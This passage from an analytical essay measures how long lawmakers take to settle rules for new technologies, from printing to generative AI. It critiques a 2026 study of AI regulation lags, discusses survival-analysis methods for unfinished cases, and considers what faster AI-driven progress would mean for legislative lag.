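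Judges have meanwhile narrowed the protection that Section 230 gives. In most American lawsuits, a defendant can appeal only after the trial court has finished with the case. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tried to appeal earlier in a set of lawsuits over social media addiction, relying on an exception for defendants who claim a right not to face trial at all. On 10 August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that it had no power to hear the appeal yet, because Section 230 provides a defence to liability but no immunity from being sued, as Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports. On Techdirt's *section 230* page, Mike Masnick argues that the court has removed the part of the law that mattered, because its main value was to end hopeless cases before they became expensive. That slightly overstates the change, since a trial judge can still dismiss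 a weak case at the outset. But if the judge refuses, a small defendant may now have to pay for a whole trial before it can appeal the refusal.

In late July, however, an appeals court sided with the platforms and blocked a Texas law that would have made them monitor and filter content. Calvert (2026), in *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas Is Marred*, worries that a dissenting judge's reasoning would weaken Section 230. Meta has asked the Supreme Court to review a Nevada decision that let the state's attorney general sue it over the design of its services, according to MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026).

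The addiction trial opened on 18 August. Eight days later, 52 attorneys general announced a settlement in which Meta, without admitting wrongdoing, agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists the changes Meta promised for teenagers, including restrictions on night-time access, limits on daily use, age verification and an independent auditor. One would expect to find such rules in a statute, but no legislature voted on them, and although they cover most of the country, they bind only one company.

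Congress has done less. In June the House passed a bill on children's online privacy and safety, but senators whose support it needed had already opposed it for doing too little to hold companies to account (Law360, *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate*). There is still no general federal privacy law. Marwick (2026) called for one in November in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*, and a bill that reached a House hearing in June would have replaced the states' privacy laws with a single national standard. Counted from 1991, the lag on privacy law is at least 35 years. Regulation of market power is no more settled. The American government is still fighting Google in court over its dominance of online advertising, and in September a judge refused to break up that part of the business.

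The lag depends on the legal problem, as it did for printing. Five years after the web opened, Americans settled whether a website is legally responsible for what its users post, and Europeans did so after nine. The United States has still not settled how far a company is responsible for designing a service that harms its users, or what it may do with their data.

Some of these problems are also younger than the web. If social media was a new use of the internet, as broadcasting was of radio, the count should restart in September 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public. The Digital Services Act came 16 years after that and the Online Safety Act 17. Those lags are about the same as the British figure for aviation. Both laws need more than twenty more years before they can pass the test.

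### Italy and the first responses to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Four months later, on 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The authority could find no legal basis for collecting so much personal information to train the system, and it objected that nothing kept young children from using ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked Italian users, added an age check, clearer notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data, and restored the service on 28 April.

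The Italian authority could act so quickly because it already existed and had the power to stop unlawful processing under the data protection regulation that had applied since 2018. This is the clearest support so far for the view that new technologies benefit from inherited institutions. But the authority could deal only with privacy, and the regulation would have been of little use if a chatbot had helped someone plan a crime.

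The table lists the main early measures, with the number of days from ChatGPT's release.

| Measure | Date | Days | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian order to OpenAI | 30 March 2023 | 120 | Service restored after four weeks |
| Chinese measures on generative AI take effect | 15 August 2023 | 258 | "Interim" by title |
| US executive order on AI | 30 October 2023 | 334 | Revoked 20 January 2025 |
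| EU AI Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 610 | Amended in 2026 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 976 | – |
| California's law on frontier AI signed | 29 September 2025 | 1,034 | – |

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful models report to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months later. The order counts as a first rule but not as a settlement, though a study that ended in 2024 would have recorded it as a success.

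### The 2026 milestone study

A study posted online in 2026 made the first serious attempt to measure these lags systematically. Its author chose six AI milestones from several fields, including language models, driverless cars and protein structure prediction. For each, the author looked for the first official recognition and the first binding rule in China, the EU, the United States and Britain, up to the end of 2025. The study splits each lag into recognition and response, as in aviation, but measures both in months.

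China was the fastest on every milestone for which it made binding rules. Its rules came 8.5 months after ChatGPT, 5 months after GPT-4 (the stronger model that OpenAI released in March 2023) and about 9.5 months after the driverless-car milestone. The United States took 24 months on the driverless-car milestone. The United States and Britain had no median lag, because too many of their lags were unfinished when the data ended. Nobody had made binding rules specifically for systems like AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Related systems can design new proteins, some of them possibly dangerous.

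The study gives two medians for China, 10.2 months and 31 months. The second comes from a "collapsed analysis", which seems to merge related milestones. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both fell under the Chinese measures of August 2023, so counting the two models separately puts two short lags into the sample for a single act of lawmaking. If all the language models count as one case, the lag runs from the earliest, GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, to January 2023, when Chinese rules on synthetic text, images and video took effect. That is a little over 31 months. The other two lags are 9.5 months for driverless cars and an unfinished one for proteins, so the median of the three is 31 months. This reconstruction is a guess, but it reproduces the figure, and the longer median is the fairer measure of how long China takes to make a rule.

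The EU's median is between 32.1 and 62.2 months in one part of the study and at least 62 months in another. Those numbers, too, seem to come from one law and two starting dates. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, 32.1 months after ChatGPT and 62.2 months after GPT-3.

The author therefore warns against taking the results as evidence of acceleration. When one law covers several milestones, the latest milestone automatically has the shortest lag. Measured to August 2025, the European lag falls from 62 months for GPT-3 to 32 for ChatGPT and about 29 for GPT-4, although the EU legislated only once. China's lag falls from 8.5 months to 5 only because ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released 3.5 months apart. The end of the observation window also makes recent lags look shorter, because a capability announced in 2024 could appear only with a lag of under two years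 or as unfinished.

The study also seems to date the EU's recognition of ChatGPT and GPT-4 too early. It uses April 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which gives a recognition lag of minus 19 months for ChatGPT and minus 23 for GPT-4. But the proposal had no provisions for general-purpose models. Legislators added a chapter on them after ChatGPT appeared, with extra duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

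The author also compares AI with aviation (23 years), the telephone (58 years from the first patent to the Federal Communications Commission) and nuclear power (4 years), and concludes that AI's timelines are compressed. The comparison is uneven because it sets the first rules for AI against mature systems of regulation for most of the others. Electricity also got its first rules quickly in Britain, where the Electric Lighting Act came in the same year as the first central power station. The result also depends on the starting date. Counting from 2012, when the success of the image-recognition program AlexNet set off the present boom in AI, would turn China's 8.5 months into 11 years. The author found no official response to AlexNet.

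The study's explanation for the fast responses is more convincing than its medians. Regulatory events of all kinds rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT to 1 a month afterwards, without a disaster to prompt them. Statistical tests could not show whether public attention caused the rise or merely grew alongside it. The quickest responses all relied on existing law. Italy used data protection law, the United States based its order on defence production law, and China built on its earlier rules for recommendation algorithms.

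### AI law at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act is the broadest AI law, but part of it is still years away from applying. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) lists the dates as the EU amended them in 2026. The Act has applied generally since 2 August 2026. Its main requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, will apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned. For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The December 2027 date is five years and two days after ChatGPT's release and more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act.

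Some of that delay may be sensible, since companies were waiting for unfinished technical standards. Still, measuring the lag to the date a law takes effect, rather than the date it passes, can add years. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act also shows this. Parliament passed it in May 2024, but the government did not expect to bring it fully into effect until 2027. By the end of 2025 Britain had passed no general AI statute.

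Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, surveyed 29 European experts about the future of AI governance in two rounds in 2024. The experts agreed that whether AI rules stay useful will depend more on how authorities implement and enforce them than on their scope or technical details. They also tended to think that the policies they most wanted, such as giving citizens a larger part in decisions, were among the less likely to happen. Only three of the 41 responses came from industry, and a survey of opinion can't establish what makes laws last. But railway history gives some support to the experts' view of enforcement, since the American rate law of 1887 did little until Congress gave its commission the power to set rates. Ojanen and colleagues add that the European Act's claim to be future-proof was arguably already weakening, because the Commission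 had proposed to loosen the EU's digital laws.

Liu writes about robots that run on general AI models, and he thinks governments may be slow to act because they can't see the robots' effects. In a warehouse where robots take over the carrying, the workers may keep their jobs while their tasks, pace and hours change, and employment statistics will not show this. Liu therefore counts the time it takes for the effects to become visible as part of the lag. The lag ends only with a substantial response, such as an enforceable duty, a formal investigation or money for the people affected. Public statements and preliminary consultations don't count. By that standard, several of the recognitions in the milestone study would not count. Liu concedes that such robots are mostly still at the research or pilot stage, so the lag he fears has barely begun.

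The United States still has no general federal AI law. In September 2026 Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills, and the President and the heads of six companies signed an accord committing the companies to internal controls and outside auditors, according to Lau and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The accord is voluntary, and so are the ten incident-handling practices that three federal agencies published in October. The Federal Trade Commission has acted more forcefully, using its old consumer protection powers to demand documents from the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic.

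Anthropic has meanwhile drafted its own federal bill, much as aviation leaders once pressed for a federal law. Lau and colleagues' *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* describes a leaked version. That draft would have outside evaluators assess the most advanced models, but the government could ask a court to block a model only if it created an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. It would also override some state laws, including California's 2025 law. Safety campaigners called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Congress has not passed. Anthropic then said it would revise the state-law provision and reconsider the thresholds.

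States have passed AI laws without waiting for Congress. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024, then postponed it before it took effect. In September 2026 California created frameworks for certifying independent evaluators and registering AI auditors, required companion chatbots to have crisis procedures, and barred employers from leaving dismissals to AI alone. An executive order had directed the Justice Department to sue states over such laws, and Republicans in Congress wanted to replace them with a federal standard. Rijo (2026), in *Democrats win Congress*, thinks the November 2026 elections blocked that plan for at least two years. Democrats will not find it easy to pass a federal law either, because they will have 56 seats in a Senate where most bills need 60 votes, and the president can veto what they pass. Lau and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech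 Policy Roundup* that the shape of any federal law is still unclear and that the states may well move first. American railway, electricity and aviation law also began in the states, and Congress eventually intervened in all three.

China has continued to add rules one subject at a time. In September 2026 it issued the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, 2026). That month it also consulted on rules for children's internet use. Liu describes a national plan for humanoid robot standards that sets priorities in six areas. This method produces first rules quickly, but it makes a durable settlement harder to identify because each new rule may change the effect of the last.

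Governments have been slow to agree on rules for autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Members of a United Nations convention on conventional weapons agreed in 2013 to start discussing them. In 2019 they adopted non-binding guiding principles, and in November 2026, after 13 years of talks, they decided to start drafting rules. The United States and Russia have both resisted a binding treaty. Governments recognized the problem before such weapons were in wide use, and nearly all the delay has been in the response. The diplomats already had an institution to work through, but it decides by consensus, so any member that expects to gain from the weapons can hold up the rest.

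Governments made their first rules for generative AI quickly, some within a year, but nobody can yet know whether any will last. China's 2023 measures could pass the 25-year test in 2048 at the earliest, and the European Act in 2049, while the American order has already failed it. The Chinese measures are interim, but we can't infer from that how long they will survive, since Britain's interim aviation Act of 1911 lasted nine years.

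## Whether the six intervals show a trend

In American federal law, the settlement lag fell with every technology, from 57 years for railways to five for the internet. British lags rose and fell with no clear trend. Since the railways, the first rule anywhere has always come within ten years of the breakthrough. The table gives each lag in years, followed by the law that ended it.

| Technology | Counted from | US federal settlement | British settlement | First rule anywhere |
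|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | 1450 | – | 107 (charter of 1557) or 260 (Statute of Anne, 1710) | 19 (Venetian monopoly, 1469) |
| Railways | 1830 | 57 (Interstate Commerce Act, 1887) | 10 (inspection Act, 1840) | 8 (British Act on carrying mail, 1838) |
| Electricity | 1882 | 53 (Public Utility Act, 1935) | 44 (grid Act, 1926) | 0 (British lighting Act, 1882) |
| Radio | 1896 | 31 (Radio Act, 1927) | 8 (licensing Act, 1904) | 7 (New Zealand Act, 1903) |
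| Nuclear energy | 1938 | 8 (Atomic Energy Act, 1946) | 8 (Atomic Energy Act, 1946) | 8 (American Act, 1946) |
| Internet | 1991 | 5 (Section 230, 1996) | 11 (e-commerce regulations, 2002) | 5 (Section 230, 1996) |

Printing has no American entry because the press was more than three centuries old when Congress first met. The figure of 11 for Britain's internet regulations is provisional because they have not yet passed the 25-year test.

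### The American decline

The five American intervals get shorter at every step, which happens in only one of the 120 possible orders of five different numbers. This is weaker evidence of a trend than it seems, because the intervals differ in the kind of event they start from. Railways and electricity start from commercial service, radio from a patent application, nuclear energy from a laboratory finding, and the internet from the public announcement of the web.

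When the same rule sets every starting date, the lags still generally shorten, but not at every step. Counted from invention, meaning the first demonstration that the technology could work, the American lags are 83 years from Trevithick's locomotive (1804), 104 from Faraday's experiment (1831), 31 from Marconi's patent application (1896), 4 from Fermi's reactor (1942) and 27 from the first ARPANET message (1969). Counted from first commercial use, they are 57, 53, 30, −11 and 1. Gross (2018) found that energy technologies took 20 to almost 70 years to go from invention to widespread deployment, so counting from deployment could eliminate any lag in the American column.

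The choice of legal problem matters as much. Depending on the problem and the starting event, the American lag is 57, 63 or 76 years for railways, 53 or 25 for electricity, 31 or 7 for radio, and 8, 16 or 37 for nuclear energy. For the internet, the lag is 5, 13 or 27 years if measured to Section 230, or at least 35 if the problem is privacy.

Taking one figure for each technology gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 4, or 144, possible series. Some make little sense, such as those that restart the count for radio in 1920 but for nothing else. Only nine of the 144 fall at every step, but a trend line fitted to the logarithms of the lags slopes downwards in all of them if the open lag on privacy is counted at its present length. The American lags probably did get shorter, although the perfectly steady decline depends on the dates chosen.

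If privacy is the internet's central legal problem, the lags are 57, 53, 31, 8 and at least 35 years. They shrink over the first four technologies, but the last lag is already more than four times as long as the one before it.

Even a real decline in federal lags need not mean that lawmakers became quicker at dealing with technology. The two longest lags, for railways and electricity, ended only after the Supreme Court ruled that states could not regulate certain interstate business. Until then, Congress had mostly left both industries to the states. By the time nuclear fission was discovered, Congress had accepted that it would regulate national industries, so later technologies did not have to wait for that change. Inherited institutions helped here, but Congress could make this change only once, so it gives no reason to expect lags to keep shrinking.

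The two slowest laws were also the ones that most threatened private profits, while Section 230, the last American law, protected internet companies from lawsuits. A law that cut those companies' profits would probably have taken longer.

### Britain and the first rules

The British lags for the same five technologies are 10, 44, 8, 8 and 11 years. A curve fitted to them falls by half about every 300 years, which is practically flat. If electricity's settlement is dated to the 1888 change in the terms of supply, its lag is 6 years instead of 44, and the fitted curve rises very slightly.

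But the British and American columns measure different railway problems. Britain's lag of ten years runs to the start of safety inspection, while America's lag of 57 years runs to the supervision of charges. Britain took 58 years to supervise railway charges. If that figure is used instead, the British series becomes 58, 44, 8, 8 and 11, and the lag halves about every 60 years. So the claim that Britain shows no trend depends on choosing an easy railway problem for Britain and a hard one for America.

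The lags show no decline when only licensing and inspection are compared. Britain took 10 years to settle railway inspection, 8 to license wireless stations and 17 to settle aviation. The long lags of the nineteenth century came from attempts to control the prices and structure of private monopolies, and the table contains no later example of that kind. The American government is still fighting Google over its market power, which suggests that such problems are still slow to settle.

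Aviation, the worked example, supports both sides. Its American lag of 23 years fits between radio and nuclear energy and leaves the rate of decline unchanged, but its British lag of 17 years is longer than any in the British column after printing except electricity's.

The first rules took 19, 8, 0, 7, 8 and 5 years to arrive. The railway figure would be 10 if the law about carrying mail is too minor to count. This is a weak decline, and nearly all of it comes from printing in Venice. Without printing, the later technology had the shorter lag in five of the ten possible pairs and the longer lag in four, with one tie. Including the telegraph would weaken the decline further. American states were already regulating it in the 1840s and 1850s, when it was still new, so it would add another short lag near the beginning.

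### Fitting a curve

An exponential curve assumes that the lag shrinks by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time:

lag = A × 2^(−(s − 1830) / H)

Here s is the breakthrough year, A is the lag for a breakthrough in 1830 and H is the halving time in years. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, and least squares finds the line with the smallest total squared error. For the American series, A is 79 years and H is 40. Generative AI broke through with ChatGPT in 2022, 192 years or 4.8 halvings after 1830, so its expected lag is about 3 years.

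That would have put the settlement in 2025, but Congress had still passed no general AI law at the start of December 2026. The miss is only weak evidence against the curve, because the standard 95 percent prediction interval for a 2022 breakthrough runs from under five months to 21 years. Extended back to 1450, the same curve predicts a lag of about 57,000 years for printing.

Adding printing to the series lowers the early part of the curve to a more realistic level, but it mixes English law with American. It also makes the decline much less steep.

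| Series | Halving time (years) | Lag for a 2022 breakthrough (years) |
|---|---|---|
| American, as in the first table | 40 | 3 |
| American, with railways settled in 1906 | 37 | 2.5 |
| American, with the internet still open after 35 years | at least 111 | at least 15 |
| American, plus English printing at 107 years | 150 | 11 |
| American, plus English printing at 260 years | 107 | 9 |
| British, without printing | 300 | 10 |
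| British, without printing, using railway charges | 60 | 5 |

Changing the American railway date hardly matters, because 57 and 76 years are both long lags. How the internet is treated matters much more, because it is at the end of the series and strongly affects the slope. Printing affects the slope even more, because it is nearly four centuries older than anything else in the series. The curve that includes printing at 107 years fits the other technologies badly. It puts the railway lag at 27 years, less than half the American figure, and the internet lag at 13 years, when Section 230 took five.

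### Why a significance test does not help

A conventional test on the slope of the American series gives a probability of about 1.7 percent, which is the chance of seeing a slope at least this steep in either direction if there were no trend. Researchers usually call anything under 5 percent significant.

The calculation wrongly assumes both that the five cases are independent and that nobody chose them or their dates with the result in mind. Legislators copied earlier settlements, as when states gave their railway commissions power over electricity, so one lag affected the next. With only five cases, changing one date can alter the conclusion, as the internet case shows.

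The measured lag for high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares within fractions of a second, depends heavily on the starting date. The notes in *Regulatory lags for new technology* date its beginning to 1998 and its rapid growth from 2005. It became controversial after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices briefly plunged. On 10 June the Securities and Exchange Commission published rules that halted trading in a share whose price moved by 10 percent within five minutes. The lag to that rule is twelve years from the beginning of high-frequency trading, five years from the start of its rapid growth, or 35 days from the crash. All three starting dates are reasonable, so someone who already believes that regulators are slow, or fast, can choose one that supports that belief.

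Trying several sets of dates makes an impressive result easier to find. If there is no trend, a series of five intervals has a 1 in 120 chance of falling at every step. Ten independent tries raise the chance of finding at least one such series to 8 percent, and 80 raise it to about half. The 144 American series share most of their dates, so they are far from independent, but a historian who picks one after seeing the others still has much weaker evidence of a trend than a 1 in 120 result would normally provide.

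Another problem is that writers compare technologies that readers know, and technologies often become well known partly because governments fought over them. VideoAge International describes a chart in The New York Times that put the American lag at 60 years for railways, 20 for radio and four for nuclear energy. Those figures also fall steadily, although two of them differ a good deal from the ones used here. Philbrick (2023), in *The U.S. Regulates Cars, Radio and TV. When Will It Regulate A.I.?*, describes two routes to regulation, a gradual one as an industry grows and a sudden one after a tragedy. His example of the second is an untested liquid medicine that killed more than 100 Americans in 1937 and led Congress to strengthen the Food and Drug Administration. A medicine that regulators dealt with quietly would not appear in such an article.

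The choice of cases can also exaggerate delay. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) traced the history of 14 hazards to health and the environment, which the agency later described as cases where officials and others had often ignored clear evidence of harm. These cases are useful for learning how warnings fail, but their average lag would be a poor guide to hazards in general, because a hazard that governments had dealt with promptly would have been unlikely to be included.

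In hindsight, it is also easy to overlook proposed rules that never became law. According to *Assessing the State of AI Policy* (2024), early fears that the speed of trains could disturb people's minds led to proposals for six-foot walls beside the tracks. The paper cites the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 as an example of policy that followed once people understood the technology. The years before 1887 can now look like a long wait for the right law, but people at the time saw a series of proposals, some of them silly, and could not know which would matter.

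Selection may work differently in different periods. Historians of the nineteenth century tend to write about long struggles and overlook quick, uneventful settlements. Writers on the present can cite any recent law as a response, including one that will not last. Together, these habits would make the lag appear to shrink even if it had not.

### Settlements that nobody can confirm yet

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they estimate the time between infection and symptoms during an outbreak. People with long incubation periods have not yet fallen ill, so they are missing from the records. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate for Covid-19 in early 2020 that rose from 3.49 to 4.69 days when corrected for these missing cases. The paper reports that the uncorrected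 average can be too low by as much as half in a fast-growing epidemic.

They call this defect truncation and distinguish it from censoring. A truncated case is missing altogether because the event that would have brought it to notice has not happened. A censored case, such as the open lag on American privacy law, is easier to deal with because the researcher at least knows it exists.

Truncation is most misleading in a search for trends. Walker conceded that it made his recent programmes look quick. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* warns of the same problem with hospital stays, because the recent patients whose stays are complete are the ones who left quickly.

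The 25-year test makes this bias much stronger. Since no law made after 2001 can have passed it yet, the longest lag that anyone can confirm is

longest confirmed lag = 2001 − breakthrough year

An interval that had ended by 2001 could be up to 171 years long for railways, but only ten for the web and zero for a technology that appeared that year. The only interval anyone could have confirmed for the internet by then was therefore bound to be short.

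Suppose that half of all technologies settle after 10 years and the other half after 40, and that this never changes. Among technologies from 1950, both kinds have passed the test, and their average lag is 25 years. Among those from 1980, the limit is 21 years, so only the faster half have passed, and their average lag is 10 years. The lag appears to have fallen by more than half in thirty years, although the average for all technologies is still 25 years.

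A shorter test would ease the problem but admit more temporary laws. A ten-year test would move the cut-off from 2001 to 2016, and Britain's internet regulations would already meet it. But the American radio law of 1912 would also meet it, even though that law was inadequate for broadcasting.

### How survival analysis treats unfinished cases

The survival models that researchers use for states still to adopt a policy can handle unfinished settlement lags too.

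The simplest version is the Kaplan–Meier method, which estimates the share of cases still unsettled after any number of years. *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data* notes that the estimate changes when an event occurs rather than at fixed intervals. In the American series, with privacy as the internet's legal problem, the waiting times are 8, 31, 53 and 57 years, plus one unfinished wait of 35. All five technologies remain unsettled until year 8, when nuclear energy settles and the share falls to four-fifths. At 31 years, one of the remaining four settles, which leaves three-quarters of four-fifths, or 60 percent.

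The internet leaves the calculation at 35 years without counting as settled, and two technologies remain. When one of them settles at 53 years, the unsettled share halves to 30 percent, and when the other settles at 57 it falls to zero. The median lag, the point where the unsettled share falls below half, is 53 years. The median would have been 35 years if the internet had been counted as settled at 35, and 42 years if it had been left out.

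Researchers look for a trend by comparing settlement rates, which are the number of settlements divided by the total years of waiting, including years that ended in no settlement. Railways, electricity and radio had three settlements in 141 years of waiting, a rate of 2.1 per hundred years. If Section 230 counts as the internet's settlement, nuclear energy and the internet had two settlements in 13 years, a rate of 15 per hundred, about seven times the earlier rate. If the problem to be settled is privacy, they had one settlement in 43 years, a rate of 2.3 per hundred, almost the same as the earlier rate.

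This calculation assumes that the chance of settlement is the same in every year of waiting. *Censoring in Clinical Trials* describes this constant-rate model and the Weibull model, which lets the chance rise or fall over time. A rising chance is plausible for laws, because users and complaints build up, but five cases are far too few to estimate how quickly it rises.

Survival analysis alone does not solve the problem posed by the 25-year test. Britain's regulations of 2002 are too recent to have passed it, so they cannot be counted as a settlement, but they do not show that Britain is still waiting either. One solution is to stop the clock in 2001 for every technology, because it is too early to tell whether later laws will last. The wait for American privacy law then counts as at least ten years rather than 35, and the later group's rate becomes one settlement in 18 years, or 5.6 per hundred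 years. That looks like an acceleration again, but it depends on a single law about atomic energy.

Another weakness of ordinary survival models is that they assume every case will eventually finish, while some technologies may never need a special law. Cure models, which medical researchers use when some patients will never relapse, separately estimate the share of cases that will never finish. Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, think policy researchers should perhaps use these models more, but warn that a later adoption can still change the result.

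A study of 83 laws, each adopted by at least 42 American states, shows how unstable early results can be. It analysed each law using only the first few years of adoptions, then added later years step by step. The estimated influence of neighbouring states often changed a good deal until about 20 states had adopted the law. For laws protecting victims of sex crimes in court, the influence was statistically insignificant with 30 states in the data, then became significant, was insignificant again with 40 and was significant again with 48. The American series has only five technologies, so any trend in it may be similarly unstable.

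### A study that could answer the question

Nobody seems to have published a study that samples technologies, dates their laws by rules fixed in advance and compares several countries. Kolacz and Quintavalla covered several centuries but picked their three subjects by hand, and admitted that finding representative cases was "a tall order". The 2026 milestone study measured several governments by one method but covered only AI.

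Political scientists have come closer on the legal side. Jordana, Levi-Faur and Fernández i Marín, in *The global diffusion of regulatory agencies*, recorded when 48 countries set up regulatory agencies in 15 sectors between 1966 and 2007. Institutions can therefore be dated on this scale, though the data start with agencies rather than inventions. *Using event history analysis in historical research* applies survival methods to the laws that many American states passed around 1900 to protect women at work, so these methods also work on old statutes.

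A better study would start from a list made for another purpose. Economists who study diffusion already have lists of more than a hundred technologies, with the year each went on sale. A researcher could draw 60 at random, 15 from each half-century between 1800 and 2000. These lists omit inventions that failed to spread, but nobody chose the technologies for their interesting legal histories. Charniga and colleagues recommend following cases forward from the first event, which here means starting with each breakthrough and then looking for laws.

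Researchers would then ask, for every technology, when a government first licensed or inspected it and when the law settled who pays for injuries, who may own it and what its owners may charge. They would need to allow the answer "existing law was enough", supported by evidence such as a court decision. Otherwise, they would count every technology without a statute as still unsettled. They would publish these rules, including what counts as a law's basic structure, before looking up any dates. To decide what counts as a response, they could use Liu's standard, which excludes mere statements and preliminary consultations.

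He also suggests recording how much of the technology a response covers. A government that quickly regulated a tenth of the machines in use would then score differently from one that regulated them all.

One group of coders should date the breakthroughs and another should date the laws, without seeing each other's results. Within each group, two people should work separately, and the study should report how often they disagree. In 2001, the European Environment Agency instead asked experts on each hazard to identify the early warnings themselves. Experts know the subject best, but they also know the outcome, so an obscure letter that turned out to be right may look to them like a clear warning. Where the evidence gives only a range of dates, such as the late 1440s for printing, the study should keep the range. Charniga and colleagues warn that replacing a range with its midpoint can bias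 the result.

The sample of countries should include some with strong central governments and some federations, because much of the American delay came from disputes between levels of government. It should also include countries that mostly copy laws from elsewhere. Twenty countries that adopt the same treaty are not independent pieces of evidence, so the analysis would have to group results by technology.

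A standard formula for survival models gives a rough idea of how many settled cases the study needs:

cases needed = 7.84 / (b × d)²

Here b is the yearly increase in the logarithm of the settlement rate, and d is the standard deviation of the breakthrough years, about 58 years if they are spread evenly between 1800 and 2000. The constant 7.84 is set to give the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a real trend at the usual 5 percent level. The study needs eight settled cases if lags halve every 40 years, 49 if they halve every century, and nearly 200 if they halve every two centuries.

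The American series has almost enough cases to detect a decline as steep as the one it shows. Its bigger problem is how its cases and dates were chosen, and adding more famous technologies would not fix that. A random sample of 60 technologies could detect a halving of the lag every century if about 50 of them had settled, but for technologies that appeared after 2001 it could still show only how long they have gone without a settlement.

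## What the record implies for an intelligence explosion

If AI made technology advance ten times as fast while lawmakers kept to their historical pace, 30 to 110 years' worth of progress could occur before the law settled. That estimate combines a forecast about AI with shaky historical curves, and people dispute both.

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes his 1965 argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design a machine better than itself. AI companies now call this process recursive self-improvement.

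### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. Their argument starts from the growth of total research effort. Human effort grows by about 4 percent a year. They estimate that AI's research effort grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year, while a model of a given ability needs about ten times less of it each year.

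Suppose AI did 1 percent as much research as people do, and that amount grew about 25-fold a year. AI would do about a quarter as much research as people after one year, and about six times as much after two. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to speed up most in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and less in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. They also think training runs can grow only about another 10,000-fold before electricity supply and other limits stop that growth.

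To illustrate a tenfold speed-up, "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" compresses the history of 1925 to 2025 into ten years, so that each event falls a tenth as far from 1925 as it really did. On this timeline, astronauts land on the Moon in mid-1929. Chemists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows in early 1927, around 200 days later (240 by the exact dates). The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

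If people sped up as much as machines, the same history would happen sooner. But MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that human thought, conversation and learning are hard to accelerate, and that many institutions keep rigid schedules. They therefore suggest a second version, in which the century's technology arrives at its real speed but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

We can also change the first version so that Congress acts at its real speed. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, the first American law on atomic energy, 360 days after the bombing of Hiroshima. In the compressed history, the bombing comes in January 1927, and technology reaches the level of 1955 by the time he signs the Act 360 days later. The Soviet Union has already tested an atomic bomb and the United States a hydrogen bomb. If we count from the discovery of fission instead, the Act arrives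 in early 1934, when technology has reached the level of 2015. The count from Hiroshima is fairer, because Congress could hardly legislate about a project that most of its members had never heard of.

### The arithmetic of relative lag

Most of the curves fitted to the historical record predict a settlement lag of 3 to 11 years for a technology that broke through in 2022. The table multiplies those lags by three speed-up factors to get relative lags. Its last column shows how short the settlement lag would have to be to keep the relative lag at 11 years.

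| Speed-up factor | Old-pace progress in a 3-year lag | Old-pace progress in an 11-year lag | Lag that keeps the total at 11 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 11 years | 11 years |
| 2 | 6 years | 22 years | 5.5 years |
| 10 | 30 years | 110 years | 13 months |

At a factor of ten, lawmakers who used to take three years would have to finish in about 16 weeks. They would also have to become that fast within the few years it took technology to accelerate. If the lag keeps halving at a steady rate,

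years needed for a tenfold fall = halving time × log₂ 10, or about 3.3 × halving time

The fitted halving times of 40 to 150 years give roughly 130 to 500 years.

The relative lag starts to grow long before the factor reaches ten. A lag that halves every 40 years shrinks by 1.7 percent a year, so it can offset a technology that speeds up by at most 1.7 percent a year.

AI itself already seems to be speeding up much faster than that. According to Salvaggio, the evaluation organisation METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". At the fastest of those historical rates, lawmakers would need 40 years to make up for a speed-up of about a factor of 2. But Anthropic commissioned the report and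 removed the evidence METR found most useful before publication. Test scores at one company are also a narrow measure, and faster progress in language models does not mean that drugs or power stations are improving twice as fast.

### Hacking, trading and self-driving cars

Individual cases can raise a similar worry without a fitted curve. The LessWrong post *regulatory lags for new technology 2013 notes* estimates lags of about 30 years for computer hacking, more than five years for high-frequency trading and more than six years for self-driving cars.

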